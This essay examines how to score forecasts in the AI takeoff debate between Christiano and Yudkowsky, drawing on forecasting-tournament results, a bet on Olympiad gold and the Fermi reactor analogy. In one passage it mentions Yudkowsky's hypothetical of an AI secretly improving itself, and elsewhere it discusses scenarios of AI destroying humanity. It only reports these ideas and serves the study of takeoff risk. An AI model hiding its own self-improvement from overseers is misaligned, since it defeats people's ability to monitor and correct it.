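| Question | Worried | Sceptics | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a leading benchmark result falls 100-fold within a month, by 2030 | 15% | 2% | 7.5 for the worried | 1.2 for the sceptics |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems by 2030 | 10% | 20% | 2 for the sceptics | 1.1 for the worried |
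| US growth averages at least 4% a year, 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 for the worried | 1.2 for the sceptics |
| World output rises more than 15% above its previous peak in one year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 21.5 for the worried | 1.7 for the sceptics |

The question about a hundredfold fall in compute comes closest to testing for sudden progress. It was the second-best question for bringing the groups together, because nearly everyone thought such a fall would probably mean that AI had learned to improve itself. It is a much more extreme version of Christiano's factor-of-four test. Such a fall would count against his view, but most people who expect a jump don't expect this one before 2030, so its absence by then would be only weak evidence against their view.

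The mathematics question has already been answered, four years early. It covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900, and the Millennium problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. The question required only that a panel agree that prompts to an AI had produced the key pieces of the proof. The result favours the sceptics by a factor of two, because they had thought it twice as likely as the worried group had. The median worried participant did not treat such a result as a warning sign, giving a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if AI solved one of these problems and about 24 percent if it didn't. Yudkowsky does treat it as a warning sign, and called the Riemann proof a canary in a coal mine. These were ten-minute forecasts, but they show that worried people disagreed about what such a proof would mean.

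The participants also disagreed about what economic growth would mean for the risk. The question about American growth did not change either group's median estimate of the risk, partly because 4 percent growth has happened before, for example in the late 1990s. The question about 15 percent world growth divided the groups better than almost any other, and their ranges did not overlap. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean more danger, eight thought it would mean less, and four saw no difference. Some argued that AI useful enough to produce that growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous, while others argued that if the world had lived through such a year, people must have learned to control the AI behind it.

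Researchers studying takeoff could ask the same growth question and avoid this problem, because Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on which view early rapid growth would favour. The researchers would only have to replace catastrophe as the final outcome, for example with a slow takeoff as Christiano defines it.

Christiano gave enough numbers in 2022 to apply FRI's measure to the Olympiad bet. He gave a hard takeoff a 30 percent chance, and said he would raise it to 50 percent if an AI won gold, which he thought 8 percent likely. These numbers imply a probability of about 28.3 percent if no AI won gold. By FRI's measure, the bet was worth about 0.011 bits to him, or 1.3 percent of what an oracle could tell him about takeoff. That made it about as informative as the sceptics' best question in the collaboration, which had a median score of 1.15 percent, although many people called the bet weak.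 Yudkowsky never said how far a gold medal or its absence would move him, so nobody can do the same calculation for him or work out how much the bet should have narrowed their disagreement.

### Did the more accurate forecasters share a view?

Most of the collaboration's questions will resolve around 2030. FRI already has results from an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another between June and October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI progress on particular tests. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, from the summary in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get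 right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The experts did better by factors ranging from 2.2 on QuALITY to 3.7 on the Olympiad. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65 to one in the experts' favour, but that greatly overstates the evidence, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four.

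The Olympiad figures can also be compared with the 2022 bet. Christiano lost to Yudkowsky with a forecast of 8 percent, which was nearly the same as the experts' figure and three and a half times the superforecasters'. Yudkowsky's 16 percent was seven times the superforecasters' figure, which earns him almost three bits of credit over them. The comparison is rough because the tournament finished several months after the two men recorded their bet, and by then one of the four contests it covered was over. Still, Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that he didn't think he knew much that superforecasters did not, and he did much better than they did on this question. Christiano would also have won the bet he offered to make against them.

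Over all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and in climate technology their forecasts were further off. For example, machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. People who expect rapid change in their own field will forecast well when it happens, so the experts' success on AI benchmarks is not by itself evidence of better judgement.

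Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the trend rule. This supports Christiano's and Yudkowsky's shared habit of starting from trends, though it favours neither man. It also provides little evidence about AI in particular, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

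FRI had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose judgement of distant risks to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of any long-term risk. In the 2021 debate, Christiano argued that good near-term forecasts should be a reason to trust someone's beliefs about powerful AI, while Bensinger thought they would be only a small part of the evidence. The result fits Bensinger's view better, but it is a weak test because the scores combined questions about AI, climate and weapons, the groups differed little in accuracy, and nobody compared accuracy with beliefs about takeoff.

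More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. FRI also runs panels of experts and skilled forecasters on AI progress, according to its *About FRI*. Unlike a single survey, asking the same people repeatedly can show whether those who said an event would change their minds do change them when it happens.

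## Can a discontinuity view decline to forecast?

Yudkowsky made few forecasts about the years before very powerful AI, and he did not think his view obliged him to make more. MIRI's summary of the debate treats unpredictability as part of the view: nobody yet knows how to build AGI, the route to it is hard to foresee, and AGI will probably surprise people. Christiano accepted that someone could believe this, but he objected when Yudkowsky also suggested that events kept proving him right.

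### The threshold argument

One reason to decline is that a theory may describe only what happens past a threshold. Yudkowsky's analogy was a nuclear reactor, where the threshold is a multiplication factor of 1. In the log he published with Christiano, he asked whether there had been an almost critical pile before the first critical one, built in Chicago in 1942, and answered, "Yes, one hour earlier." Earlier nuclear experiments had produced hardly any net power, so power output would have given no warning.

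Someone counting neutrons would have had plenty. If the multiplication factor is *k*, one neutron from an outside source leads to *k* neutrons in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and so on. As long as *k* is below 1, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

| Multiplication factor | Total neutrons per source neutron | Reciprocal of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
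| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1.001 | Grows without limit | – |

The count is hard to extrapolate because it rises more and more steeply as the pile approaches the threshold. But its reciprocal falls towards zero, and a physicist can plot the reciprocal to estimate where the threshold is.

Enrico Fermi's team did essentially this. They stacked graphite and uranium in layers, measured the neutrons as the pile grew, and plotted a quantity that would reach zero at the critical size. Fermi's 1952 account, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, puts that point at about the 56th layer. The team knew in advance that the 57th layer would be enough. Herbert Anderson, who supervised the last night of building, stopped after the 57th and left the control rods in so that Fermi could start the reaction the next day.

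Although the final step took hours, the physicists also had a longer warning, because they had tracked their progress towards it for more than a year. In 1941, at Columbia University, Fermi measured a factor of 0.87 for an arrangement of uranium and graphite, after allowing for the neutrons that escaped from a small pile. Purer materials and better designs raised the factor above 1 the following summer.

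Crossing the threshold did not produce an immediate explosion either. The pile ran at about half a watt, and its neutron count took a minute or two to double. A small share of fission neutrons emerges seconds late, and without them the doubling would have taken about a second. So the existence of a threshold doesn't determine how long it takes to reach it or how fast growth is afterwards.

The same sum can describe AI research. Suppose each unit of progress leads, through better AI tools, to *k* further units. If *k* is 0.5, AI doubles the output of human researchers, and if *k* is 0.9, AI multiplies it by ten. Christiano's forecast included a system that makes humans and AI together twice as good at further AI progress, and he asked whether Yudkowsky could at least grant, by continuity, that such a system might exist.

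If the factor rises smoothly from 0 to 1, it has to pass through 0.5, where researchers would see the doubling. But Yudkowsky can reply that one new idea might take it from 0.1 to 1.2, and researchers would then never see the doubling. In Chicago the factor rose gradually because no single layer made much difference. The two men disagreed about whether AI research is like that, so the analogy can't settle their disagreement.

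Christiano allowed for one case in which the approach to a hard takeoff would be invisible. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day became willing, he thought a hard takeoff was very likely. This resembles Anderson's pile when it was finished but still had its control rods in.

### Is there a warning quantity?

The threshold argument justifies declining to forecast only if nobody can measure progress toward the threshold. This could be because no suitable quantity exists, or because one exists but nobody has identified it.

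Yudkowsky's remarks mostly fit the second possibility. He guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, someone could look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it, because every process has some continuous step. But he did not expect the continuous step to be the one people were watching. He pointed out that nobody woke up a year before September 11, 2001, to a news story one tenth as large.

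Christiano asked whether graphs of a model's error against its size would look distinctive as AI reached what Yudkowsky called the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky replied that the decisive technology might at first show no big jump on existing tasks, but do well on some less popular tasks and improve much faster with scale on those. On this account, the less popular tasks would give a warning, but few people would be watching them.

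Yudkowsky was also doubtful about general measures of progress. When Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls, Yudkowsky said that would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. He asked what the vertical axis on a graph of real AI progress would even be. He had a rough feeling, though, that progress had been faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020.

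In a log he published with Yudkowsky, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher in the 2021 discussions, described a difference that might separate the two views. Shah expected the rules of thumb inside AI systems to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to the long-range planning that Yudkowsky fears, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. A reliable measure of how deeply a system plans would test this disagreement more directly than sales or economic growth, but the researchers did not have one.

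Someone who expects a discontinuity might claim that no warning quantity exists. That is a strong claim about AI, and one successful early-warning measure would refute it. If they claim only that nobody knows which quantity to watch, they are describing the current state of research, and that gives people a reason to search. Fermi's team knew what to count because they had a theory of chain reactions before they built the pile. Yudkowsky claims to understand something deep about intelligence, so it is fair to ask whether his theory implies what to count.

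### Knowing the end but not the path

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, defended a more general refusal to forecast in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish easy predictions, such as that an ice cube will melt in hot water, from hard ones, such as where each of its molecules will go. Similarly, a beginner can predict losing to a top chess program without being able to predict its moves. The book treats the outcome of building superintelligence as an easy prediction and the date as a hard one.

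The distinction between predicting the end and predicting the path is sound, but takeoff speed is part of the path, like how suddenly an ice cube melts. If AI's path is too hard to predict, that is a reason not to name dates or benchmarks, but it is equally a reason not to be confident that the economy will stay on trend until the last moment. Yudkowsky was confident of this, calling it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling of world output would come before an AI consumed the solar system in a matter of days.

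The examples are also easy because people have watched many ice cubes melt and many beginners lose, but Yudkowsky counts only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings.

Christiano wondered whether Yudkowsky had a very broad range of takeoff speeds in mind, so that "less than a month" got a lot of probability because so many numbers are less than a month. Yudkowsky answered "not exactly?", but the idea still matters because it would let someone expect a sudden takeoff while knowing nothing about the path. Suppose takeoff lasts between an hour and ten years. Spreading the probability evenly over powers of ten gives a 58 percent chance of less than a month, while spreading it evenly over the ten years gives less than 1 percent. Ignorance alone is therefore no reason to prefer either view, and someone who spreads the probability over powers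 of ten needs a reason for doing so.

Yudkowsky's own history shows another difficulty. In 2008, he concentrated on an interesting way for AI to advance, arguing that it could become very powerful by improving itself. AI then became far more capable without doing so, largely because companies trained it with much more computing power, a boring route that he had missed. In his recorded conversation with Ngo, he said that his old arguments were still correct but that other things had been true as well, and had happened first.

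Ngo replied that those arguments had relied on an unstated premise, that nothing else would come along to make them less relevant. With that premise included, the arguments were incorrect, rather than correct but about the wrong subject. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state such premises explicitly. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the path is hard to foresee, but it also shows that knowing what lies past a threshold is not much use without some idea of what will happen before anyone reaches it.

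### No forecast, no vindication

Christiano said he was fine with a disagreement that had no observable consequences before the end, but in that case he did not think Yudkowsky should claim that his own worldview had made great predictions or that the opposing one had made bad ones. His objection follows from the likelihood ratio, which is one for any event that is equally likely under both views.

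How much credit a forecaster deserves also depends on whom he is compared with. Yudkowsky described a line running from Robin Hanson's view to his own, and said that 2015 to 2020 had turned out further towards his side than he had expected. If Hanson is at 0, Yudkowsky at 1 and events at 1.5, Yudkowsky was wrong, but less wrong than Hanson. That is a fair claim against Hanson if both had stated their positions beforehand, but not against Christiano, who said that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky answered that Christiano also needed to have said so in advance.

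AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol shows why written forecasts matter. Yudkowsky used the match as an example of the superforecasters' failure, recalling that he and they had given AlphaGo about a 20 percent chance of winning. A LessWrong reader checked this and found that the day before the match, the probability was 65 percent on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 64 percent on Metaculus. Yudkowsky may have had another source in mind. But if these were the forecasts and his own was 20 percent, the forecasters gave AlphaGo's win more than three times the probability he did.

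Cotra argued that a view as confident as Yudkowsky's had to show somewhere before the end. In the log published by Yudkowsky and Christiano, she told him that he presented his view as open to anything, when in fact it was narrower than Christiano's because he was more confident that powerful AI was coming soon. It should therefore make some strong predictions that Christiano would reject, including predictions about what AI could not do before the decisive insight. (She also cited a two-thirds chance of doom by 2030, which Bensinger later said was a misreading of Yudkowsky.)

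A calculation shows how far her argument goes. Suppose one forecaster gives very powerful AI a 60 percent chance of arriving by some date and another gives it 20 percent. Suppose they also agree that it is 70 percent likely if an earlier event happens, such as AI doubling programmers' productivity, and 10 percent likely if that event doesn't happen. The first forecaster must then give the earlier event an 83 percent chance, and the second 17 percent. If the event happened, it would favour the first forecaster by five to one.

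If the first forecaster rejects the shared assumption, he can give the earlier event the same probability as his rival does and still think powerful AI is 60 percent likely whether or not that event happens. This is close to Yudkowsky's position, since he thinks the decisive system may have no useful predecessor. Cotra is right that the confidence must show up somewhere, but that may be only in beliefs about what an early event implies, which nobody can check until it is too late.

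The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written about how probability theory limits the changes of mind a person can expect. For example, one should never think it more than 50 percent likely that one's probability for something will later double, because today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who is already 95 percent sure therefore has much more room to become less sure than to become surer. It is reasonable to ask that person what would count against their view, but not to ask for a series of dramatic confirmations.

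Yudkowsky gave better answers to the second question. He told Ngo that his view mainly ruled out AI reaching certain levels and then staying there for ten years while companies perfected the technology, got it approved and spread it through the economy. In a later note, he said he would be "very pleasantly surprised" if systems able to raise world output dramatically were actually used to do so for five years. These are forecasts about the path of AI progress, though he added that no single principle guaranteed them.

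Christiano thought that if a strange prototype can jump from useless to world-ending, we should sometimes see others jump from useless to merely very valuable. Yudkowsky compared the jump to an AI system that starts working only once its builders learn about batch normalisation, a technique for stabilising training. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he did not expect it to happen to the best system in a field, because its builders have already found the easy improvements.

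Yudkowsky expected few such traces because he thought regulation would keep new products from earning much, and that the decisive system would be special because it would be the first to cross the threshold of generality. Christiano said this removed many of the easily specified differences between their views.

The second reason is hard to reconcile with using AlphaGo and the Wright brothers' aeroplane as evidence for the threshold. If the threshold is unique to general intelligence, they are weak evidence that it exists, because neither crossed it. If they are good evidence because such jumps are common, then someone can estimate how common they are and forecast how many will occur in the next few years.

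Christiano asked whether AGI was the only case Yudkowsky had studied in which a deep theory predicted the end of a surface trend. A LessWrong reader who largely shared Yudkowsky's outlook offered the Phillips curve as another case. The curve was an observed relation in which lower unemployment went with higher inflation. In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps independently argued that it would not last, because people would come to expect the inflation and adjust to it. In the recession of 1973 to 1975, unemployment and inflation were both high. A discontinuity view could make the same kind of forecast as Friedman and Phelps, who did not know when the trend would break but named it, explained why it would break and said in which direction.

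### Ngo's demand for advance predictions

On September 14, 2021, a few hours before the debate with Christiano began, Ngo made a broader demand. He asked what successful predictions had come from *expected utility*, the idea that an agent gives each outcome a value and a probability and chooses the action with the best average result. Yudkowsky's argument that powerful AI would be dangerous relied heavily on this idea, which he regarded as a deep description of anything that can steer the future.

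Yudkowsky thought evidence for the theory was everywhere, because people want some things more than others, expect some things more than others, and combine the two when they act. If a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, the theory predicts that they will look for another. He considered the Apollo programme much deeper evidence than anything in economics, because creatures that evolved on the savanna had gone to the Moon.

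Ngo found these examples too obvious because everyone already expected them. He thought a deep theory should give insight in unexpected areas, and found it strange that one could have so many implications nobody can yet check without offering anything new that people can check now. Yudkowsky compared him to someone who rejects evolutionary psychology because its most obvious prediction, that people enjoy sex, is common sense.

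Ngo gave probability theory as an example of a simple idea that had produced novel predictions, through results such as the central limit theorem. Yudkowsky replied that by that standard he could claim every algorithm based on expected utility as a success, which he thought would be too easy and invalid. He also said he would love to have detailed predictions that no other theory made, but compared this to wanting ten billion dollars.

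A reader later offered the kind of advance prediction Ngo wanted. Bacteria can often convert one nutrient into another and back, depending on which is scarce. If evolution has made them efficient in the way the theory describes, they should not run both conversions at once, because that would waste energy. The reader made this prediction without having seen any experimental results. It shows that the theory can be used to make novel predictions, but confirming it would provide little evidence about how suddenly AI will become powerful.

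Yudkowsky was right that a theory can earn credit for explaining what people already know. Einstein's theory of gravity gained support by accounting for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. A known fact supports a theory over its rivals if the theory implies it more strongly than they do. But almost every theory of behaviour implies that people pursue what they want, so the everyday examples barely favour his theory over the others.

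Ngo also worried that clever people often overestimate how well a theory fits old data, and he thought advance predictions protect against this. Yudkowsky objected that only someone who derives predictions incorrectly can make any theory fit. Ngo answered that they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his correctly. Ngo's answer seems right, especially since Yudkowsky is so confident in his conclusion and the data consist of two examples.

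Yudkowsky said he adjusted his confidence instead of giving up. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest without a tested theory of forests, who still tries to work out which way is north but should walk on with less confidence than someone holding a map. He added that if his claims had been matters of thermodynamics, he would not be having the debate.

Ngo did get a few concrete guesses from Yudkowsky by asking what AI would do before the world ended. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by online companions with impressively humanlike conversation, which companies could release without regulatory approval, and that was a good guess. He also said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised, though two months later he softened this to something he would "very tentatively guess". Companies now sell driverless taxi rides in several American cities,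 so the guess was wrong in the ordinary sense of "commercialised".

In a later conversation published by Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky applied Ngo's standard to Dario Amodei's view of AI, which he thought was close to Christiano's. He counted GPT-3 as some evidence for that view because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of it. But he did not think GPT-3 showed that a much larger GPT would reach human level.

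### What counts as a track record?

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined Yudkowsky's past claims and argued that people were giving his judgement too much weight. Around the turn of the century, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to cause human extinction soon and thought his own small team had a substantial chance of building AGI by about 2010. Garfinkel also listed Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky was confident that AI progress would be abrupt, concentrated in one project and possible without much computing power.

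Yudkowsky and his defenders objected that the first two claims came from his teens and early twenties, and that he had publicly renounced the thinking behind them. Garfinkel had been open about choosing mostly unfavourable examples. The third claim is the most relevant to takeoff, and it shows how hard qualitative forecasts are to score. Yudkowsky thinks events since 2008 support his view over Hanson's because AI became general faster than Hanson expected. Garfinkel counts the same events against Yudkowsky because progress took enormous amounts of compute and several large companies. Both descriptions are accurate, and the 2008 debate contains no probabilities for deciding how much each should count.

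People on LessWrong also argued about what "track record" means. One commenter wanted to reserve the phrase for forecasts with probabilities and clear rules for settling them, writing "Log score or it didn't happen." (A log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.) Another complained that the first commenter had objected when Yudkowsky claimed a good record based on qualitative successes, yet had shared a post in which Garfinkel used qualitative failures to argue that Yudkowsky's record was bad. The second commenter thought it would be odd to leave Linus Pauling's achievements in chemistry, or his bad arguments for large doses of vitamin C, out of his track record just because he hadn't expressed them as probabilities.

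The complaint about double standards is fair. A strict meaning of "forecast" excludes both Yudkowsky's early warnings that AI would matter and his early mistakes, and leaves him with very little on takeoff apart from the Olympiad bet. A broad meaning covers much more, including those warnings and mistakes, but someone has to decide which remarks to count, and people who admire Yudkowsky will choose differently from people who don't.

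### The same test for gradualism

At the end of his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had put the same question to the theories in Christiano's essay. He thought much of the essay was devoted to explaining why those theories did not even have to fit the known facts about human evolution. In his view, people demanded advance predictions very selectively.

Christiano's gradualist view does forecast that world output will double in four years before it doubles in one. But nobody can check that soon, and in the meantime a gradualist can find a measure that stayed smooth after any surprise, as happened in the argument about Go. Yudkowsky wrote that "trend lines permit anything" and imagined survivors of a sudden takeoff drawing a curve through the last three years of data and agreeing that everything had been on trend.

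The effect of searching afterwards is easy to calculate. Suppose ten independent measures each have an 80 percent chance of staying smooth if gradualists are right and a 20 percent chance if they are wrong.

| Evidence | If progress is gradual | If it is discontinuous | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measure named in advance stays smooth | 80% | 20% | 4 for gradualism |
| At least one of ten stays smooth | Nearly 100% | 89% | 1.1 for gradualism |
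| A measure named in advance jumps | 20% | 80% | 4 for discontinuity |
| At least one of ten jumps | 89% | Nearly 100% | 1.1 for discontinuity |

Smooth curves and jumps identified only after the event are therefore almost worthless as evidence for either view. Yudkowsky's list of AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 has the same weakness as the trend lines he mocked.

Yudkowsky also suspected that gradualists could change which early systems counted as a warning. He asked whether programs that write simple games and predict protein structures already satisfied Christiano's forecast. Christiano said no, because the condition was that AI should double the speed of AI research as a whole, with all the bottlenecks that occur in practice. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if human journal editors slowed everything down forever. Christiano replied that the condition would then never be met and he would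 have been wrong. His forecast could therefore be shown wrong, though researchers would still have to agree on how to measure the speed of AI research.

He gave another usable rule in terms of money. He is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost, though a factor of ten would not surprise him in a case picked for its success. In a LessWrong comment, he gave the example of someone spending $1 billion and then earning $100 billion a year. A single clear case in AI would be a serious problem for his view.

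Yudkowsky doubted the reasoning behind such rules, which assumes that investors act early on what they can foresee. He argued that financial markets have far more well-informed participants than AI does, yet they were swinging sharply that week over the Chinese property developer Evergrande. He had read about its troubles several weeks earlier. Christiano noted that the market had fallen only 1.5 percent since the previous Friday, after drifting down 2.5 percent over two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger swings closer to Evergrande.

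Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether trend-following would have worked before humans dominated the planet. Yudkowsky thought a gradualist 20,000 years ago would have dismissed handaxes as less impressive than wasp stings. Christiano thought brains and then culture had been changing faster and faster for so long that a careful observer would have expected something enormous within tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky was not sure he could have seen that without knowing the outcome. Neither can show which trend an observer would have picked, so human origins are an equally poor test of gradualist forecasting and of Yudkowsky's.

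Another LessWrong reader proposed a more testable form of gradualism, in which the more effort people put into improving a measure, the more reliably it follows its trend. The reader who had brought up the Phillips curve suggested ways to bet against this, including on the maximum lifespan of laboratory mice. If the diseases of ageing share an underlying cause, fixing it should make lifespan jump suddenly, much as Yudkowsky expects a jump from finding the core of intelligence. This bet would not be about AI, but whichever side won could collect.

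### What silence permits

Someone who makes no near-term forecasts can still point out a bad argument. Yudkowsky offered his scenario of an AI secretly improving itself as a counterexample to Christiano's reasoning about slightly worse predecessors, and stressed that it was not a prediction. A counterexample only has to be possible. He can also argue for a sudden takeoff from human evolution or from the nature of intelligence, and ask people to prepare for it.

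But he can't use surprises as evidence, or say that they keep proving his rivals wrong, if he gave them no higher probability than his rivals did. He also loses a way to discover his mistakes. Christiano said he wanted bets partly to have a reason to take Yudkowsky more seriously if Yudkowsky was right, and to give Yudkowsky some feedback if he was wrong.

He can make forecasts despite his uncertainty, as he did for the Olympiad. But where he gives no number and expects the same trends as everyone else, quiet years can't count against his view. People then have to judge it by the arguments for a threshold, and they can't expect to learn from a smooth decade whether those arguments are wrong.
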